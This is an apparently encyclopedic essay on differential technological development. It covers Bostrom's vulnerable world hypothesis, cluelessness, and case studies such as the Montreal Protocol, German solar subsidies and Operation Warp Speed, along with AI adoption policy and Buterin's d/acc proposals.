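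Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, governments cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate. As remedies, he considers much stronger global governance and much stronger policing, including constant surveillance of everyone.

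If each draw has a 0.1% chance of being black, 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Drawing faster doesn't change that figure, but it leaves people less time between draws to change their institutions.

The urn analogy leaves out how inventions interact. For example, a cheap test for new diseases could make a later discovery in biology much less dangerous. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that societies survive unforeseen dangers by creating knowledge quickly, so a society that avoids every untested idea leaves itself exposed to them.

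Others worry more about the remedy, because a government that could watch everyone might become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom recognizes this danger and does not claim that the hypothesis is true. Humanity's survival so far is limited evidence against the hypothesis, because a civilization that had drawn a black ball might have no survivors to observe the outcome.

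### Acting when the sign is unknown

Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that would overturn a conclusion about what to do, not just adjust it. For example, faster medical research saves lives, but it may also bring forward engineered pandemics, which could make it harmful overall. It could still be beneficial if it helps make people rich enough to pay for safety, unless rivalry between countries stops them. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom found it very hard to tell whether economic growth was good or bad for humanity's long-run prospects.

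Suppose each undiscovered consideration has a 30% chance of reversing the verdict. If one remains, today's verdict has a 70% probability of matching the final one. That probability falls to 58% if two remain and to about 53% if three remain, which is little better than chance.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. Helping someone across a road might change which people meet and which children are born, and one of those children's descendants might be a tyrant. But not helping could also lead to a tyrant, and we have no reason to think that less likely, so we can reasonably ignore the possibility. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad effects, and no clear way to weigh them.

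Faster progress fits the second description. A careful person might be unable to say whether the chance that it improves humanity's prospects is 40% or 60%. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, 40% is a reason to oppose it and 60% is a reason to support it. Choosing 50% to call the effects equal would be arbitrary.

One response is to count only the effects that people can estimate. Clancy's figures then make science an excellent investment, but this approach leaves out the effects that could matter most. Greaves has shown more sympathy for another response, choosing work aimed directly at the long-run future, where the intended effect is more likely to outweigh the side effects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise support well-targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress, while Ord suggests favoring some kinds of progress over others.

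The uncertainty matters less for small decisions than for large ones. A doctor developing a better treatment can weigh a clear benefit against a tiny, unknown effect on the risk of extinction. A government considering halting a whole field has to compare the danger of the next step with the danger of waiting. If the halt is a mistake, people may die for lack of a medicine, but the government can lift the ban. Extinction is irreversible, which is a strong reason for caution about a particular step that might cause it. It is a much weaker reason to stop progress in general, because a long halt would also prolong existing dangers.

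## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

People may be able to tell which of two inventions should come first even if they don't know whether faster progress is good overall. Europeans crossed the Atlantic three centuries before the smallpox vaccine, and the diseases they carried killed a large share of the people in the Americas. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* uses this example to argue that order can matter a great deal, even if people eventually invent everything.

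Differential technological development means delaying risky technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. In the earlier example, the harmful technology arrived in year 10, but the protection wasn't in place until year 12. Cutting research from 8 years to 5, or adoption from 4 years to 1, would put the protection in place in year 9, a year before it was needed. Delaying the harmful technology to year 13 would also leave a year to spare.

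### Bostrom's two statements

Nick Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that any ban on a commercially valuable technology could be fully enforced. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology were a tiny self-copying machine that consumed all living things. He thought people had more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

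An advance that helps offense and defense equally can still favor one side when defenders are close to saturation or slow to install repairs. So Bostrom's claim that such advances are "neutral from a security perspective," unless responsible countries make them, is too simple.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turned the idea into a general principle that gives priority to existential risks, including natural ones. *Differential technological development*, a summary of his writings, quotes his reply to the objection that such efforts are futile because somebody will eventually develop any feasible technology. He answers that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also observes that scientists rarely use the futility argument against increasing their own funding.

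Self-interest can make it tempting to argue that someone else will develop a technology anyway. Suppose an invention would bring a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the whole world. If another country is certain to develop it anyway, the first country can't prevent the harm by holding back, and it would lose the benefit. But if holding back would delay the invention by five years, the world would have that time to prepare.

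### How one technology makes another safer

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, develop the principle into an approach for research funders, regulators and companies. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Sandberg, one of the coauthors, gives examples of each:

| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at a coal plant |
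| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the basic technology | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

Safety features can fail if engineers add them late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Many officers resented the locks, and Sandberg cites a report that the military may have set the codes to all zeros.

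Protective technologies are most likely to work when they act directly on the problem, people can agree whether they have succeeded, and engineers can improve something that already exists. Encryption that resists quantum computers meets all three conditions. Sandberg thinks the approach is less suited to general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. It is therefore easier to apply to a particular use of AI, such as finding software flaws, than to AI as a whole.

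### When people can delay or hasten a technology

Bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority controls it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large industrial plants, which has helped to limit their spread. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. The US government was much less successful at restricting exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, because anyone could copy the code.

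Sandberg finds that no ban has been completely effective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans for this reason, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a house lock is useful even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, probably delayed some kinds of reactor by making them more expensive to develop. A monopoly can also make delay possible. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

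Most technologies have several developers, and each may fear that the others won't slow down. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how countries can rush to deploy something dangerous because they expect a rival to gain the advantage if they wait. Suppose that each country that rushes causes expected harm of 3 to both itself and its rival, and that rushing alone takes 4 from the rival:

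| | Country B waits | Country B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: +1 |
| Country A rushes | A: +1, B: −7 | A: −6, B: −6 |

Each country is better off by 1 if it rushes, whatever the other does, but if both rush, both end up much worse off than if they had waited. Nicholson's reasoning about the railways to Seistan was similar. A binding agreement would solve the problem, but the countries would need a way to detect cheating. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum discussion of safety technologies, quotes a warning that delay may be difficult unless a single developer or a small coordinated group leads the field.

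A single funder can hasten a protective technology even if others don't see its value. If ten funders consider a useful project and each independently has a 20% chance of recognizing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Delaying a harmful technology is harder because every laboratory has to hold back. With ten laboratories, each with a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is also about 89%.

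Money can bring a technology forward by years. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program sped up the atomic bomb and the moon landing by at least a decade. But both projects were part of a contest between great powers and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary research program can achieve.

### The Collingridge dilemma

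In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with any attempt to control technology. When an invention is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A policy of favoring protective technologies in 1930 would probably have favored chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Engineers developed them in the late 1920s as a safe substitute for the refrigerants of the time, some of which were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. By then factories were making about 800,000 tons of the two main kinds a year.

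Some effects are easier to foresee. Physicists knew before they built an atomic bomb that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. When a technology improves steadily, as DNA sequencing has, people can also predict some uses from its falling price. And if a technology spreads slowly, people may notice its harms while few depend on it. But Sandberg also describes failures of foresight. Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on how surfaces reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers used it to develop stealth aircraft.

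*Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends assessing what people know about a technology separately from what they can control. The hardest cases include broad, vaguely defined capabilities, a description that fits AI well. People can preserve some control by keeping old systems working or building new ones that are easy to change, as British officials now recommend for encryption.

An earlier version of *Differential technology development* (2022) argues that the approach can still help when people learn of a harm only after the technology has spread widely. Ozone policy and solar power are examples.

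### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew, and industrial countries agreed to stop nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries set up a fund that paid them roughly $4 billion over three decades to switch. Members also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

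The world has since phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty controls. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Using a model, Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 without controls. They assumed that CFC production would have kept growing by 3% a year, which may be too pessimistic, since some users might have switched to substitutes anyway.

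The treaty still deserves most of the credit. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, mostly gave up its search for substitutes around 1981, when further regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty seemed likely. The limits on CFCs created a market for substitutes that companies had little reason to develop before, so the same policy delayed the harmful technology and sped up its replacement.

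Enforcement was imperfect. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The episode supports Bostrom's view that an imperfectly enforced ban can be enough when a small breach does only a little damage. Many of the substitutes spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

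### Paying for solar power

In 2000 Germany guaranteed people who installed solar panels twenty years of payments at about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they produced. This was many times the market price of electricity, and customers paid the difference through their bills. By the end of 2010 Germany had more than 40% of the world's solar capacity, despite its cloudy weather. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built large factories to supply Germany and other subsidized markets. Panel prices fell by about 90% over the following decade.

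The policy was a very expensive way to cut Germany's own emissions. In 2012 the economists Manuel Frondel, Christoph Schmidt and Colin Vance estimated the cost of the solar subsidies at about €100 billion. Frondel and colleagues had earlier estimated that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide with solar panels cost about €716, roughly fifty times the price of a European emissions permit at the time.

That calculation leaves out the benefit to other countries, which could later buy panels at lower prices. The discussion of learning curves cites Goksin Kavlak and colleagues' estimate of how much research contributed to the fall in panel costs. They also estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall from 1980 to 2012. The two shares overlap because growing sales paid for much of the private research. Todd Gerarden estimated that subsidies around the world raised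 solar installations by 49% from 2010 to 2015, even without counting the innovation they encouraged. Counting that innovation raised the estimated environmental benefits by at least 22%.

Subsidies probably brought cheap solar power forward by years, though nobody can say how many of those years were due to Germany alone. Japan, the United States, Spain and China also supported the industry, and the first solar cells came from research long before Germany's law. The example is most useful as a guide to mass-produced goods. A subsidy for using a vaccine, for example, would achieve little before anyone had designed one that worked.

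### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to develop, manufacture and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. Its budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion by that autumn. It supported six main vaccines and paid in advance for factories and doses, so that manufacturers could start production before the final trial results.

Two of the six received US authorization by the end of the year. The program had aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

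Some of the speed would have come without Warp Speed. Moderna received nearly $1 billion from the US government for development, whereas Pfizer took no development money from the program and still won authorization a week earlier. But Pfizer had a $1.95 billion US order, payable only if its vaccine succeeded, and its German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government. Any company with a working vaccine could also expect enormous sales. Warp Speed probably made more difference to manufacturing and to Moderna's progress than to the date of the first authorization.

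Even a small gain in speed would have repaid the cost. US agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million, so $18 billion is worth spending if it prevents 1,800 deaths. Covid-19 was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021. This comparison strongly supports paying for factories early in a pandemic, but it isn't evidence that the same money could have produced a vaccine against a harder disease, such as HIV.

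### Slower adoption while people learn

Governments can also influence how quickly each part of the economy adopts a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous, and assumes that people learn about the danger over time. In the model, the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

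A simplified example shows why. Suppose a hospital system would gain 1 by adopting an AI system this year instead of next year. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, which people will discover within the year. If the hospitals have already adopted it, they can't remove it, and the loss is 5 times its productivity next year:

| Productivity next year | Gain from adopting now | Expected loss | Better choice |
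|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 | Adopt now |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 × 5 × 3 = 1.5 | Wait |

Rapid improvement makes the possible loss larger but adds nothing to the gain from starting a year early.

Companies may adopt AI too soon because other people bear part of the damage. If the hospitals' owners would bear only a fifth of the loss in the second row, they expect to lose 0.3 and have a reason to go ahead. A tax of 1.2 would make them take the rest of the loss into account. But the same tax would also stop a translation company from using AI, even if its mistakes did little harm and were easy to correct. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a uniform rule helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarizes their tentative advice as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular sectors.

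The example assumes that people will discover the danger whether or not the hospitals use the system. If they can discover it only through use, they will learn nothing about it during a complete halt. They would do better to try the technology first where they can reverse its effects, and to watch the results closely.

The economist Joshua Gans argues that liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, often works better than restrictions in advance, since regulators don't have to predict the harm. The case for liability is weakest for the largest possible harms, because a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its assets and no court could compensate people for extinction.

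### Early access for defenders

An AI company can change the order of access to a single tool by giving it to defenders before attackers can get it. The value of this lead depends on how long defenders need to use it:

time to spare = lead − time to find, fix and install

If defenders have a six-month lead and need one month to find a flaw, two to fix it and two to install the fix everywhere, they finish a month early. If installation takes eight months, they finish five months late. That helps explain why Anthropic's Project Glasswing did more for companies that could repair their own code than for software that depended on volunteers. Publishing a fix can also end the defenders' lead on that flaw, because attackers can study the fix.

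Nobody can know in advance how long a lead will last. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University published a copy that August, using about $50,000 of computing power. Copying a leading model is now far more expensive, but rival companies can also spend far more. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc* (2025) that, for capabilities that depend on computing power, a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Other well-funded developers would catch up much sooner.

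A lead can also end early if somebody leaks access. Since 2008 Microsoft has given selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it publishes the fixes. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company from the program for breaking its confidentiality agreement. If each organization with early access has a 1% chance of leaking it within six months, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organizations and over 99% with 500. A small program is easier to keep secure, but it leaves out most of the people who need protection.

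It may also be hard to say who counts as a defender. A government agency may both protect its own country's networks and break into those of other countries, and a tool that finds flaws helps with both jobs. A company can require partners to report the flaws they find, but it can't easily check that they report all of them.

Giving defenders early access to a tool works best when it exposes problems they can fix before attackers get it, and when defenders have prepared before they receive it. A bank that has tested its emergency procedures and knows what software it runs can use a six-month lead far better than one that spends the first four months listing its software. The lead helps only against attacks that need the new tool, and the attacks that British officials reported in November 2026 did not need it.

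### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed his own version of the idea, "d/acc," where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. The name is a response to "e/acc," or effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress in general. Buterin shares its enthusiasm but thinks the pursuit of profit alone won't lead people to the best technologies.

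Buterin divides defense into four areas: physical infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security, and tools that help people judge information. His recommendations include clean indoor air, secure operating systems, and supplies that don't depend on long international routes. Bostrom had recommended surveillance to reduce risk, whereas Buterin wants protection that doesn't give a government or company much more power. He argues that free societies do better when defense is easy, citing Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent without a strong central government.

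Buterin is also more reluctant to delay anything. He thinks medical regulators worry too much about deaths in a failed experiment and too little about the people who die while waiting for a treatment. For example, if a medicine would prevent 1% of deaths from tuberculosis, malaria and HIV, delaying it by a year would lead to about 25,000 more deaths. This is a strong objection to slowing biology in general, but a weaker one to delaying an experiment that makes a virus more contagious, unless that experiment would also lead to the medicine.

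AI safety researchers objected that Buterin's plan was too slow. Better air filters and more secure computers might take decades to spread, while extremely powerful AI might be only a few years away. In *d/acc*, his 2025 update, he calls this the most compelling criticism he received. His first answer is to impose liability, including on the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. This would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

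If that were not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Each large AI machine would contain a chip that stopped it unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could exempt one country's army while shutting down everyone else's machines.

If the computing power available for AI would otherwise grow fourfold each year, a 90% cut would return it to its level 1.7 years earlier, and a 99% cut to that of 3.3 years earlier. Buterin regards such a cut as a way to gain time for better defenses, since people would eventually find ways around it. The plan is in some tension with his wish to avoid central control, because all three bodies would have to sign, and any one of them could stop every large AI machine in the world by refusing.

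### Who decides what is defensive

Funders can't favor protective technologies without deciding which ones they are. Sandberg thinks people often disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether the technology is good. Nielsen has found more disagreement, even among thoughtful and well-informed people, and gives several examples:

- A missile shield protects a country from attack. But a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first, and its rival may attack before the shield is ready.
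- A vaccine protects people who have it. An army could also vaccinate its own side and then release the disease.
- Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with powerful AI, or give companies and governments a way to control them.

Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He thought it could help defenders catch up after the invention of dangerous self-copying machines. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would call building it a safety measure. He suggests that people tend to see a technology as protective when it addresses the danger they are discussing most at the time.

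Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify, but doesn't think this defeats the principle, just as disputes about the meaning of freedom don't make freedom worthless. He would spread the decisions among many people instead of giving them to a central authority. In his experience, this is easier when people are supporting projects than when they are opposing them. He once advised a program in which the public helped decide how to divide money among projects, and many participants hated his proposal to let people pay to reduce a project's share.

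Nielsen recommends that funders get independent judgments from people with different views and repeat them as circumstances change. These judgments could help a funder notice that a missile shield has begun to alarm a rival, but stopping the project may be hard once factories and jobs depend on it. Cleaner indoor air is a much easier case because a ventilation system is of little use to an attacker and protects everyone in the building, whoever paid for it.
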